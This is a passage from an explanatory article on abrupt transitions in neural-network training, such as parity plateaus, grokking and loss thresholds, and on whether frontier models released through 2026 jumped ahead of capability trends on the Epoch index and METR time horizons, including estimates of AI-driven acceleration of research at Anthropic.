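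- The timing depended mostly on the random starting weights. Runs with the same starting weights but different examples finished at similar times.
- A wider network should search faster, as more people looking for a lost key would. Beyond a certain width, the networks got no faster.

Instead, the average gradient differs slightly between the positions that matter and the rest, and training gradually amplifies the difference. The researchers analysed this exactly in a simplified network, where each relevant weight grows at a rate equal to the product of the other relevant weights. The arithmetic is nearly the same as in the three-number model of induction heads. Three relevant weights that each start at 0.01 take 50 units of time to reach 0.02, 90 to reach 0.1 and 99 to reach 1. Barak and colleagues proved that, when the input is long and three or more positions are relevant, this network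 has an error of at least 49% for nearly all of its training time.

They also found a simple progress measure, the largest distance any single weight has moved from its starting value. It rises during the plateau, and it distinguishes a network learning the parity from one training on random labels.

### Escape from a metastable state

According to a rival view, some networks make no progress during the plateau because they are stuck in a metastable state, a valley in the loss that is not the deepest one, and they escape by chance. Exact gradient descent would never leave the valley. But most training estimates the slope from a small random batch of examples, and the errors in those estimates shift the weights slightly. A series of these shifts may eventually carry the network out.

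Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, describe the average escape time τ with a formula that chemists use for reaction rates:

τ = τ₀ × e^(ΔE/T), where T is proportional to η/B

ΔE is the effective height of the ridge, and τ₀ is a constant. T acts as a temperature. It rises with the learning rate η (the step size) and falls with the batch size B, because larger batches give less noisy estimates. The exponential makes escape times very sensitive to these settings. If ΔE/T is 5, halving the learning rate raises it to 10 and makes the average escape time about 150 times as long.

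In the standard theory of such escapes, a network's chance of escaping in the next step doesn't depend on how long it has been stuck. If the average time to escape is 5,500 passes through the data, about one run in ten escapes within 580 passes and another one in ten takes more than 12,600. Even someone who knew the average exactly couldn't closely predict when a single run would escape.

Ersoy and Wiesner tested the formula on a linear network (one whose output is a weighted sum of its inputs) with 170 weights and two features to learn. From a random start, the network learned both features in about ten passes. To trap it, they first trained it with a penalty on large weights strong enough to make it lose one feature, then relaxed the penalty. The network stayed trapped for about 5,500 passes, then abruptly learned the missing feature. They repeated this at five learning rates, with 50 runs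 at each. The logarithm of the average escape time rose almost in a straight line with B/η, as the formula predicts (R² = 0.991, where 1 is a perfect line).

That fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because lower learning rates slow all training, whether or not there is a ridge to cross. If escape time had simply been inversely proportional to the learning rate, a straight line through the same five points would still have had an R² of about 0.91.

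The mechanism also probably doesn't explain the classic cases, because it needs both a penalty on large weights to create the ridge and batch noise to cross it. Power and colleagues' famous run had no weight penalty, and Nanda and colleagues' run had no batch noise, because it used the whole training set at every step. In Ersoy and Wiesner's theory, a stronger penalty raises the ridge and lengthens the wait, but in modular arithmetic stronger weight decay shortens the wait. Yang (2026), in *Feature Lottery?*, measured this at six strengths and found the delay proportional to the strength raised to the power −1.23, so halving weight decay makes the delay about 2.3 times as long. Yang also calls the plateau metastable, but attributes the escape mainly to weight decay.

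Ersoy and Wiesner's linear network cannot memorise its training examples either. The version with only 25 training examples looks most like grokking, but its training error stayed on a plateau until the network escaped it. In the original grokking experiment, training error had been close to zero for at least 99,000 steps when test accuracy jumped.

None of this rules out noise-driven escape in other networks. Power and colleagues found that adding some noise to training helped their networks to generalise, which is consistent with such escape. Ersoy and Wiesner suggest that the word "grokking" may cover several mechanisms, and *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) warns that similar learning curves can have different causes. The timing can be partly random with or without noise-driven escape. In the parity experiments, however, most of the randomness in timing came from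 the starting weights, so the approximate timing was settled when the run began.

### The logarithmic axis

A commenter on *Why I Think Abrupt AI Takeoff* objected that grokking in the original paper looks sudden only because the graph has a logarithmic axis. Such an axis gives steps 100 to 1,000 the same width as steps 100,000 to 1,000,000, although the second stretch is a thousand times longer. The objection is easy to check using the round figures Power and colleagues give for their division run and a logarithmic axis that starts at step 10.

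| Part of the run | Steps | Share of a logarithmic axis | Share of an ordinary axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting the training set | Up to 1,000 | 40% | 0.1% |
| Little or no generalisation | 1,000–100,000 | 40% | 9.9% |
| Rise to near-perfect test accuracy | 100,000–1,000,000 | 20% | 90% |

If the run had lasted ten days, the network would have fitted its training set in the first 15 minutes. Its accuracy on unseen equations would have started to rise at the end of the first day and kept rising for most of the next nine. The objection is correct for this run, because the rise was slow. On a linear axis, the network's early fit to the training set stands out.

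Unlike the division run, Nanda and colleagues' run shows a plateau and then a sharp drop in test loss even when training steps are plotted on a linear axis. If its first 14,000 steps were spread over ten days, the network would memorise its examples on the first day. Test loss would then stay flat until late on the seventh day and drop sharply over the remaining days. The difference may well come from weight decay, which was strong in this run and absent from the division run.

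A second objection is that a sudden rise in accuracy can come from how accuracy is scored. Boaz Barak's essay *Emergent abilities and grokking* gives the analogy of an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height of the athlete's jumps grows steadily, but the share of successful attempts shoots up when that height passes one metre. Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023), in *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, showed that even simple linear models can grok for this reason alone. Scoring cannot fully explain grokking in modular addition, because the test loss, which has no pass mark, also falls suddenly there.

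Barak allows that such jumps can be real, because many useful tasks themselves require a long series of steps without a mistake. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes 20 steps in a row 12% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds 82% of the time.

### Grokking in language-model pretraining

Large models may not grok. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) traced the delay in generalisation to the overall size of the weights. A network with large weights can fit its training examples and still do badly on new ones, and it generalises only once its weights have shrunk to a suitable size. Liu and colleagues used this to produce grokking on images, language and molecules, and to eliminate it on algorithmic tasks. But according to *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025), producing grokking outside algorithmic tasks requires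 greatly inflated starting weights, and studies that do not inflate them report ordinary generalisation.

Language-model pretraining also differs from these experiments because a model sees most of its text only once. The model has no small, fixed training set to memorise over thousands of passes, and researchers have no natural set of unseen examples to compare with it. Those looking for grokking in pretraining have to build substitutes for both.

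In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) used ten evenly spaced checkpoints of OLMoE, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They counted a piece of training text as memorised once its loss became low and stayed low. They grouped the texts by when this happened and matched each group with the most similar benchmark questions in mathematics, code, common sense and a specialist scientific subject.

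Li and colleagues found that different groups of text settled at different times, and accuracy on the matching questions jumped some time after that. They call this local grokking, because the whole model did not grok at once. Groups that settled later usually had longer delays before the jump. The model had to memorise much more text before accuracy jumped on mathematics and code than on common-sense questions.

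The jumps themselves are less convincing than the staggered timing, because the researchers grouped the benchmark questions by when the model began to answer them consistently correctly. A group chosen this way will show a jump at that moment almost by definition. The researchers also fine-tuned each checkpoint before testing it, so it is unclear how much of the pattern comes from pretraining, as Muckatira and colleagues object in a later paper.

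Li and colleagues also looked for internal progress in OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks, or experts. After the loss on a group of texts had settled, the routes that similar texts took through the experts kept becoming more similar. This similarity correlated with benchmark accuracy at 0.92 or more in absolute value in all four subjects, while training loss tracked accuracy poorly in mathematics and code. The correlations were calculated from ten checkpoints at most.

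In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test on much smaller models, with 35 to 130 million parameters. They used pairs of sentences from BLiMP, the grammar test that also appears in the BERT experiments. In one pair, the model should prefer "Raymond is selling this sketch" to "Raymond is selling this sketches". They counted a pair as exposed if either version of the phrase that decides it, here "this sketch" or "this sketches", occurred word for word in the training text.

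The models reached 80% accuracy on exposed pairs first. In the 60-million-parameter model, unexposed pairs caught up after a delay that depended on the grammatical rule and on the random seed:

| Grammatical rule | Delay in steps |
|---|---|
| Determiner and noun ("this sketch"), first set | 100–500 |
| Determiner and noun, second set | 0 |
| Subject and verb, first set | 300–500 |
| Subject and verb, second set | 300–900 |
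| Irregular past forms ("went" and "gone") | 500–600 |
| Sentences like "There is soon to be a cat existing" | 400–500 |

The training loss fell smoothly throughout. Random splits of the same pairs did not produce these delays, but that doesn't prove that exposure caused them, because phrases that occur in the training text probably also contain more common words, which could make them easier for other reasons. The six sets were also selected from BLiMP's 67. The researchers excluded 19 that the models learned too early, 27 on which the models never reached 80%, and others that did not suit the method.

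The delays are also short compared with the one in the original experiment, where near-perfect accuracy on unseen equations took roughly a thousand times as many steps as fitting the training set. The longest delay in Muckatira and colleagues' models was 900 steps. By step 2,000, after about 200 million tokens of text, every rule in the table had passed 80% on unexposed pairs in at least two of the three runs.

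## Jumps in capability between released models

A generation jump is a gain in capability from one frontier model to the next that is larger than the earlier trend predicts for the time elapsed. Customers can look for these jumps even though they see only finished models.

### Months ahead of trend

The most widely used scale is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150, and places every other model relative to those two. Researchers can measure a jump much as AI Impacts measures a discontinuity, but in months and from a straight line fitted to the models that set a record on release:

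months ahead = 12 × (score − trend on release date) ÷ points per year

Epoch AI estimates the slope at 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, and at 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Reasoning models are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026. According to the November 11 issue of Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, it scored 174, beating the record of 169 set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. At the trend rate of 14 points a year, the 5-point gap equals about 4.3 months of progress. Whether that counts as a jump depends on how long Astra had held the record. Astra was not in the data that Epoch used on September 1, so it had probably been out for less than ten weeks. If so, Fable 5.2 was at least two months ahead of the trend.

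The jump is larger when measured from the trend line than from the previous record, because Astra, which held that record, was already above the line. Epoch's line, extended from June, reaches about 167.9 on November 9. Fable 5.2 was 6.1 points above that, or 5.2 months ahead of the trend.

Five months is a lot for this series. The table compares Fable 5.2 with five of the 13 record-setting models that determine Epoch's line.

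| Model | Release | ECI | Trend that day | Months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.64 | 137.30 | −0.6 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.67 | 141.02 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 150.29 | 152.44 | −1.8 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.71 | 160.13 | 1.4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.48 | 161.95 | 0.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 | 167.9 | 5.2 |

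None of the 13 was more than about six weeks ahead. The comparison is slightly unfair, because a fitted line always passes close to the points that determine it, and Fable 5.2 came five months after the last of them. Epoch allows for this with a prediction interval, which gave a new record-setter on November 9 a 90% chance of scoring between 164.4 and 173.9 if the old trend still held. Fable 5.2 scored just above that range, and a score that high had roughly a one-in-twenty chance.

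The scores are also uncertain. Claude Fable 5's 90% interval runs from 159.3 to 165.8, or nearly three months of progress in either direction. Scores can change between versions of the index, as when Gemini 3 Pro's went from 154.0 in an earlier version to 153.1 in September 2026, a difference of three or four weeks of progress.

The table may understate the jump at o1-mini, because it compares the model with the line for reasoning models. When o1-mini came out, the line for older kinds of model stood at about 132.6, 4 points below o1-mini's score. Those older models were improving by 6 points a year, which put o1-mini eight months ahead. At the later rate of 14 points a year, 4 points equal less than three and a half months. The size of a jump in months therefore depends on which rate of progress is treated as normal.

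METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, uses a scale with a more concrete unit. A model's time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long a human expert would need, at which the model succeeds half the time. Horizons grow by multiplication, so the conversion into time uses doublings:

months of progress = doubling time × log₂(new horizon ÷ old horizon)

METR previously estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months. The essay *METR Time Horizons* puts growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, up from threefold a year before 2024. Its author expects growth to return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning makes up a sizable share of compute spending and can no longer grow faster than the rest.

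In practice the method is imprecise at the longest horizons. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of about five hours and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, about twelve. That increase is 1.26 doublings, or 8.8 months of progress at the older rate and 4.6 at the newer one. But the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long. At the newer rate, those limits correspond to about a week and about thirteen months of progress, so it was unclear from METR's data whether Opus 4.6 was a jump at all.

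### Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026, is the main case in this debate. Anthropic scores its models on AECI, its own version of the index, which includes internal benchmarks, so AECI and ECI scores are not directly comparable. To look for an acceleration, Anthropic estimated one slope up to a chosen model and another after it:

| Model at the break | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
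|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

Opus 4.6 came out two months before Mythos Preview. If progress was 4.28 times as fast between the two releases, those two months brought more than eight months of progress at the earlier rate. This is the largest estimate and also the least reliable, because the steeper slope depends almost entirely on one model.

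Other estimates are lower. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the writer Benjamin Todd estimates from a later version of Anthropic's chart that about six months of progress happened in two months. Anthropic published that version with Opus 4.7 and included a line through its frontier models up to Opus 4.6. The line rises by 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it. That puts the model 5.1 months ahead of the line, which implies about seven months of progress in two.

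Whatever caused the jump in Mythos Preview did not produce a similar one in Opus 4.7, which came out nine days later. Opus 4.7 was 1.0 point above the same trend line, which is less than a month ahead and within the error bars. On Epoch's index, it scored 0.95 points higher than Opus 4.6, released ten weeks earlier, while the industry trend would have added 2.7 points in that time.

A larger model would explain this. Todd notes that Mythos costs about five times as much as Opus, which suggests it is about five times larger. A company gets the gain from moving to a larger class of model only once, and it can't keep making models five times larger every two months. The next Opus, back at the old size, would then fall on the old trend, as it did.

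*dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a series of notes on the forum LessWrong, suggests another reading of Opus 4.7, in which Mythos Preview may have been on Anthropic's usual compute trend and Opus 4.7 well below it. If so, Opus 4.7 stayed on the capability trend with less compute than normal, and better methods must have made up the difference. This is speculation, but it shows that a return to the capability trend is weak evidence unless the compute is known.

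Anthropic may also have been catching up. On Epoch's scale, Opus 4.5 was 4.3 points below the industry's trend line on release, and Opus 4.6 was 2.2 points below. Todd cites an outside estimate of about 161 for Mythos Preview on that scale. The estimate may be slightly too high because Anthropic had assigned the score of 130 to the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch's trend line was at about 159.5 when Mythos Preview was released, so the model was at most six weeks ahead of the industry's trend, even though it was five months ahead of Anthropic's own.

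Todd guesses that the two indices disagree because AECI contains more coding and agentic tasks, in which a model acts over many steps, while the upper end of ECI depends more on mathematics. A reader replied that the outside estimate simply converts Anthropic's own AECI scores, so different tests can't explain the gap. The reader is probably right about this comparison. The two estimates compared Mythos Preview with different sets of models.

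Agentic training is a more worrying explanation, because its effects might compound. The argument is that once a model can plan and correct its own mistakes over several weeks of work, it should soon manage several months, and time horizons should grow faster than exponentially. A commenter on Todd's essay objected that handling multi-week tasks well does not make junior programmers ready to run a project lasting years.

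The remaining explanation is that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's research. In an informal survey, staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, up from an earlier median estimate of two times for Opus 4.6. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, thought the true figure for Mythos Preview was about 1.6 times. Since research also needs compute, Todd reckons that multiplying labour productivity by 1.6 makes overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast. The models that could have helped build Mythos Preview were also weaker than it.

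Todd thought that a fluke, catch-up or an unusual increase in compute was more likely than either of the compounding explanations. The public record supported that view for several months. GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5 set records in April and June, but neither was far above the trend line. By mid-August, the line was 2 points above Fable 5's score, and no model had beaten it. A lasting threefold or fourfold acceleration across the industry would have put later models far above the line.

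### One step or a steeper line

A single model far above trend may be one step up, after which progress continues at the old rate, or the first sign of a trend break. With t₀ as the date of the change, the formulas are:

step: score = a + bt + J after t₀

trend break: score = a + bt + d(t − t₀) after t₀

J is the height of the step and d is the increase in slope. For an old rate of 14 points a year, the table shows how far above the old line a model would be after a single step of 6 points, or after the rate doubles.

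| Months after the change | Single step | Doubled rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0 |
| 5 | 6 | 5.8 |
| 12 | 6 | 14 |
| 24 | 6 | 28 |

After five months the two are indistinguishable, and telling them apart requires results from several more models. A forecaster who picks the wrong one at month five will be off by 22 points at month 24, which is more than a year and a half of progress at the old rate.

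Enough time has passed since the 2024 acceleration for it to pass this test. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* compares a single straight line with a line that bends once, separate lines for reasoning and other models, and several smooth curves. Epoch found acceleration on three of four measures. The exception was WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks.

The date of the break is less certain than its existence. Epoch AI's earlier analysis put the break in April 2024 on ECI, but on METR's time horizon it found a 40% acceleration in October. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* places the start of faster growth in time horizons around February or March. The first reasoning model, o1-preview, came out in September, and several models without its kind of training are already on the faster trend.

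Epoch's scores support this doubt. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, the highest score on the index rose only from 126.2 to 126.5. Over the next twelve months, the best score among models that Epoch classes as non-reasoning rose by 11 points. GPT-4's score is very uncertain, with an interval more than nine points wide, but something other than reasoning seems to have sped up progress in early 2024. A single line through all the non-reasoning models rises 6 points a year, which is an average of the slow year and the fast one.

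### Anthropic since October 2025

The evidence for a second trend break comes mainly from one company. METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, where they interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data, including unreleased models' scores. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), they estimate that Anthropic is now improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. They call this estimate highly uncertain and would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

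The published case rests on AECI scores, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found more informative. Since October 2025, these scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), which amounts to almost two years of earlier progress in one. The interval covers only statistical error. Bot Mutiny adds that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the analysis is done, and that it falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR says the lower figure could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

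A single jump at Mythos Preview would also raise the average rate since October, so the ratio alone can't rule one out. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models could fit a jump with no change in the rate afterwards. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) The unreleased models make that explanation much harder to defend, because they continue to diverge from the earlier trend. Adding them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

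There may have been both a jump and faster progress afterwards. When dprkay redrew METR's chart, a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fitted the data quite well. The ratio was 1.69 when dprkay delayed the change in slope until ten weeks after Mythos Preview was ready, to allow researchers time to learn to use it. dprkay also drew a separate line for the Opus models, which rises by 34.8 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos models. Those lines would soon cross, so one of the rates has to change. dprkay guesses that the smaller Opus models were catching up by learning from the larger models' outputs.

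A lasting increase in the rate of progress can look like a one-time jump. If a rate of 13.6 points a year became 1.9 times as fast in mid-October 2025, the new trend line would be 5.8 points above the old one by April 7, 2026. Anthropic placed Mythos Preview the same distance above the old line. The agreement is partly luck, and nine days later Opus 4.7 was nearly five points below Mythos Preview on the same scale. Still, part of the apparent jump in April may have been the first clear sign of a faster trend, and the rest may have come from the model's larger size.

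In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist responded to METR's findings by splitting Epoch's frontier by company. On this account, the 2024 acceleration was OpenAI's. Anthropic's models show no break that year but do show one in late 2025, even on the public index. Each company sped up once, about twofold, and then set the frontier for a while, so the industry as a whole did not double its speed twice and is not moving at four times its original rate.

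Anthropic's public scores fit this account. The company's best ECI score rose by about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and by about 22 points a year from then to Fable 5, or 1.7 times as fast. OpenAI's best score rose less steadily, by less than 3 points in the 17 months after GPT-4, then by 7.6 with o1-mini, and then by about 16 a year. This looks like a one-time jump combined with a faster trend afterward, and it is hard to justify calling the speedup "twofold" if the comparison starts at GPT-4.

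nostalgebraist uses the history to question the cause. Nobody credits AI agents with OpenAI's speedup in 2024, because the agents of the time were not good enough. Perhaps Anthropic simply began large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later, and got the same one-time gain. METR agrees that factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025, but guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is also confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

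If AI is responsible, it must be helping researchers a great deal. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from the doubling. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Capability grows through more training compute and through better algorithms. If only the algorithms speed up, they must more than double their pace to double the total. For example, if each had supplied half the growth, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast. Allowing for uncertainty about how much of the speedup is due to AI, Cotra uses two to three times.
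2. Better algorithms come from researchers' labour and from experiments, which need compute. If the two matter equally, the pace of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so labour must become four to nine times as productive.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months at the higher pace, the necessary gain may be about tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold, which Cotra finds surprisingly close. The match is weaker than it looks, because Anthropic had earlier suggested that doubling the pace of progress would take about a 40-fold gain, and a separate METR study found that programmers greatly overestimate how much AI helps them. If the required gain could be anywhere from fourfold to 40-fold, nearly any survey result could look like confirmation.

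Future scores may distinguish the two explanations better than surveys can. If the cause is a late start on reinforcement learning, the trend line should bend once and then stay straight. If the cause is growing help from AI, the line should keep getting steeper, unless harder problems or limited compute cancel the gain. dprkay suspects that it is already steepening, with an acceleration of about 1.5 times for much of 2026 and twofold only recently, but there are too few models to be sure.

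### What the scale does to a jump

If a gain of 14 ECI points and a tenfold increase in time horizon each take about a year, then a gain of 5 points corresponds to a time horizon about 2.3 times as long. On a linear axis marked in hours, a rise from 10 to 23 minutes is barely visible, while a rise from 10 to 23 hours looks like a sudden jump, even though both represent about 4.3 months of progress.

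Measuring a model's lead over the trend in months removes much of this problem. Stretching the vertical axis moves the model and the trend together, so it doesn't change the date when the trend reaches the model's level. But when a model is well above trend, that date is still in the future. Researchers have to extrapolate to find it, and a trend that is straight on one scale may be curved on another.

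Whether a model appears to be ahead of the trend also depends on the required success rate. Todd reports that Opus 4.6 was slightly above METR's trend at 50% success, and on it or slightly below at 80%, so a company could have presented the model as either ahead of schedule or slightly late.

Benchmarks may also make progress look steadier than it is. As dprkay points out, benchmark designers respond to the latest models, and developers may train their models with the benchmarks in mind. If harder tests appear whenever models improve, the combined index could hide a real jump or create a false one. ECI and the time horizon could share this distortion, which would make their agreement about 2024 weaker evidence than it seems. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are also getting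 harder to measure.

The widest disagreement is between benchmarks and everyday work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) converts the best ECI score of September 2026 into a time horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success. OpenAI's own estimate for real research tasks inside the company was about 12 minutes, which is 133 times shorter, and Google's was about 9 minutes. When Naam compares the same models on both measures, the gaps shrink to 33-fold and 41-fold, still far too large to be noise.

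A shorter horizon doesn't by itself mean slower progress, because horizons on harder tasks could double just as often. Naam's more important finding is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's trend predict. Naam discusses the objection that some real tasks are impossible. If 15% of them are, a model has to complete 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall, and if more than 20% are, no model can reach 80%. Even a large improvement in the model would then barely move the 80% horizon.

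## How changes inside training runs add up to differences between models

Customers compare only finished models, so a sudden change during training affects what they see only if it leaves the new model with something the old model lacked when its training stopped.

### When a transition separates two generations

Suppose an ability appears abruptly at some point in training. What customers see depends on where that point falls in each run:

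| When the ability appears | Earlier model | Later model | Difference between releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before either run ends | Has it | Has it | None |
| Too late for the earlier run, in time for the later one | Lacks it | Has it | The ability is new |
| Too late for both runs | Lacks it | Lacks it | None |

Induction heads form early in every ordinary transformer with two or more layers, so they can't explain why one release is better than the last.

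Different language models learn many simple skills in a similar order. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tracked 91 small tasks through the first trillion tokens of training. The tasks ranged from copying a word to translating "hola" into English and spelling the result backwards. The models came from four families and had 410 million to 13 billion parameters. For each model, the researchers ordered the tasks by the first checkpoint at which the model passed 80% accuracy. These orders had an average correlation of 0.81 across 45 pairs of models, including pairs trained on very different data. Copying came first, and multi-step arithmetic and harder reasoning came near the end.

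If models learn skills in the same order, a stronger model differs from a weaker one mostly in the later skills, because both have learned the early ones. But the orders agreed much less when the researchers set the pass mark relative to each model's own best score. The checkpoints were also about 20 billion tokens apart, too far to show whether a skill arrived suddenly.

Some abilities have still not appeared by the end of a fairly long training run. In one test in *Physics of Language Models* (2026), the prompt lists three people's birth years and matches each of three other people to someone born in the same year. The model must then combine two of these statements to answer a question. Guessing scores 33.3%, and models with 8 billion parameters still scored close to that after a trillion tokens of ordinary pretraining. If a company's next model learned to do this, its customers would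 see the ability appear without any earlier sign of it.

One new ability rarely causes a jump between model generations. Every new model can do some things that its predecessor couldn't, and the trend already includes the usual number of these new abilities. A model exceeds the trend only if one sudden change in training affects a large share of what the measure covers, or if an unusually large number of such changes occur between the two models being compared.

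### How many small steps make a smooth curve

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, explain how abrupt learning of individual skills can produce a smooth fall in total loss. They make three assumptions:

1. Knowledge and skills come in indivisible units, which they call quanta. A network has either learned a given unit or it hasn't.
2. Some units reduce the loss more than others, and networks learn the most useful ones first.
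3. The frequencies with which predictions call on these units follow a power law.

Under the third assumption, the share of predictions that need the k-th skill is

p_k = k^−(α+1) ÷ ζ(α+1)

Here α is a positive number, and the constant ζ(α+1) makes the shares add up to 1. With α = 1, the text requires the tenth skill a hundredth as often as the first.

In the simplest version, each prediction needs exactly one skill. Its loss is b before the network has learned that skill and a afterwards. Once the network has learned the first n skills, the average loss is

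L_n = a(p_1 + … + p_n) + b(p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …)

Because all the shares add up to 1, this equals

L_n = a + (b − a)(p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …)

The remaining sum is close to the area under the curve k^−(α+1) from n onwards, divided by ζ(α+1). That area is n^−α ÷ α, so

L_n ≈ a + (b − a) × n^−α ÷ (α ζ(α+1))

The loss above the floor *a* therefore falls as a power law in the number of skills learned, even though the network learns each skill in a single step.

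Michaud and colleagues assume that every skill takes up the same number of parameters, so a network with ten times as many parameters learns ten times as many skills. They also assume that a skill half as frequent takes twice as many steps to learn, so the number of skills learned in S steps grows as S^(1/(α+1)). With α = 0.4, training for ten times as long gives about five times as many skills.

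The same formula implies that once a network has learned n skills, the next one removes about α/n of the loss still above the floor. With α = 0.4, that is 4% after ten skills, 0.04% after a thousand and 0.00004% after a million. This would explain why the transitions broad enough to show on a language model's loss curve happen so early. A later model might have ten thousand skills that its predecessor lacked without any one of them standing out in the loss.

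The model works very well on a task designed to fit it. Each input specified one of 500 subtasks, and each subtask was to determine whether a particular set of three bits, out of 100, contained an odd number of ones. Subtask frequencies followed a power law. Small networks learned individual subtasks suddenly, roughly from the most common to the rarest, while the average loss fell smoothly.

The evidence from language was weaker. In Pythia, a family of open language models, the loss on most tokens improved at several model sizes rather than at one, so each of those tokens would have to depend on several skills. Michaud and colleagues also tried to find the skills by sorting 10,000 tokens into groups with similar gradients. The group sizes fell with a slope of about −1.24, against a predicted −1.08, and the uncertainty was at least 0.2. They call the assumption that everything a model learns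 is discrete their riskiest.

Work from 2026 strongly supports the idea that staggered steps add up to a smooth curve. Wang and colleagues found S-shaped learning curves for single tokens during training, and the same shape when they compared finished models. They trained about 60 models, from roughly 400 million to 6 billion parameters, on 10 billion tokens each. The loss on a typical token fell over a narrow range of model sizes, and the spread of these drops across model sizes reproduced the smooth average curve. This is the closest test of whether the pattern within training runs carries over to model generations, though an S-curve captures only the largest drop on each token.

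The assumption that skills are independent has held up less well. In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) model skills that build on one another. In their model, the time to learn a skill is proportional to its difficulty, given what the network has already learned, divided by its frequency. On 64 toy tasks, the fall in average loss was 22.6 times as broad as the fall on the median task. Dependence between skills makes larger jumps possible, because a network could learn several skills in quick succession after learning one that they all require.

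However, a smooth power law is not itself evidence for discrete skills. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) predicts how fast loss falls with more data from how quickly correlations between tokens in text weaken with distance and how much a longer context reduces uncertainty about the next token. The predictions matched experiments on two small datasets very well.

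If the quantization model is roughly right, the breadth of a test largely determines how abrupt progress on it looks. A test that depends on one skill, or on several that models learn at about the same time, will show a jump. A broad index averages over skills that models learn at many different times, so it should rise smoothly unless something speeds up the learning of many of them at once.

### Loss thresholds

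In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues found a more direct link between checkpoints and finished models. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested checkpoints on twelve benchmarks about every 43 billion tokens. When they plotted scores against pretraining loss, the points for all three models fell on the same curve. A small model late in training and a large model early in training had the same score if they had the same loss.

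On eight of the benchmarks, scores rose steadily from the start. On the other four, exam questions and school mathematics problems in both languages, all three models stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and scores climbed below that. The researchers also trained 28 smaller models from scratch on up to 500 billion tokens each, and the finished models stayed close to chance on the same four benchmarks.

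A threshold of this kind can turn a change during training into a difference between generations. With a fixed amount of text, loss depends on the number of parameters N roughly as

loss = floor + (N₀ ÷ N)^α

As an invented example, suppose the floor is 1.7, α is 0.3, and a model with 1 billion parameters finishes at a loss of 2.4. It never reaches 2.2, so it stays at chance. A model with 10 billion parameters finishes at about 2.05. Partway through its training it passes 2.2 and begins to improve, so customers see an ability that the smaller model lacked. A model with 100 billion parameters finishes at about 1.88. It also passes the threshold, but customers see only a higher score because the previous model already had the ability.

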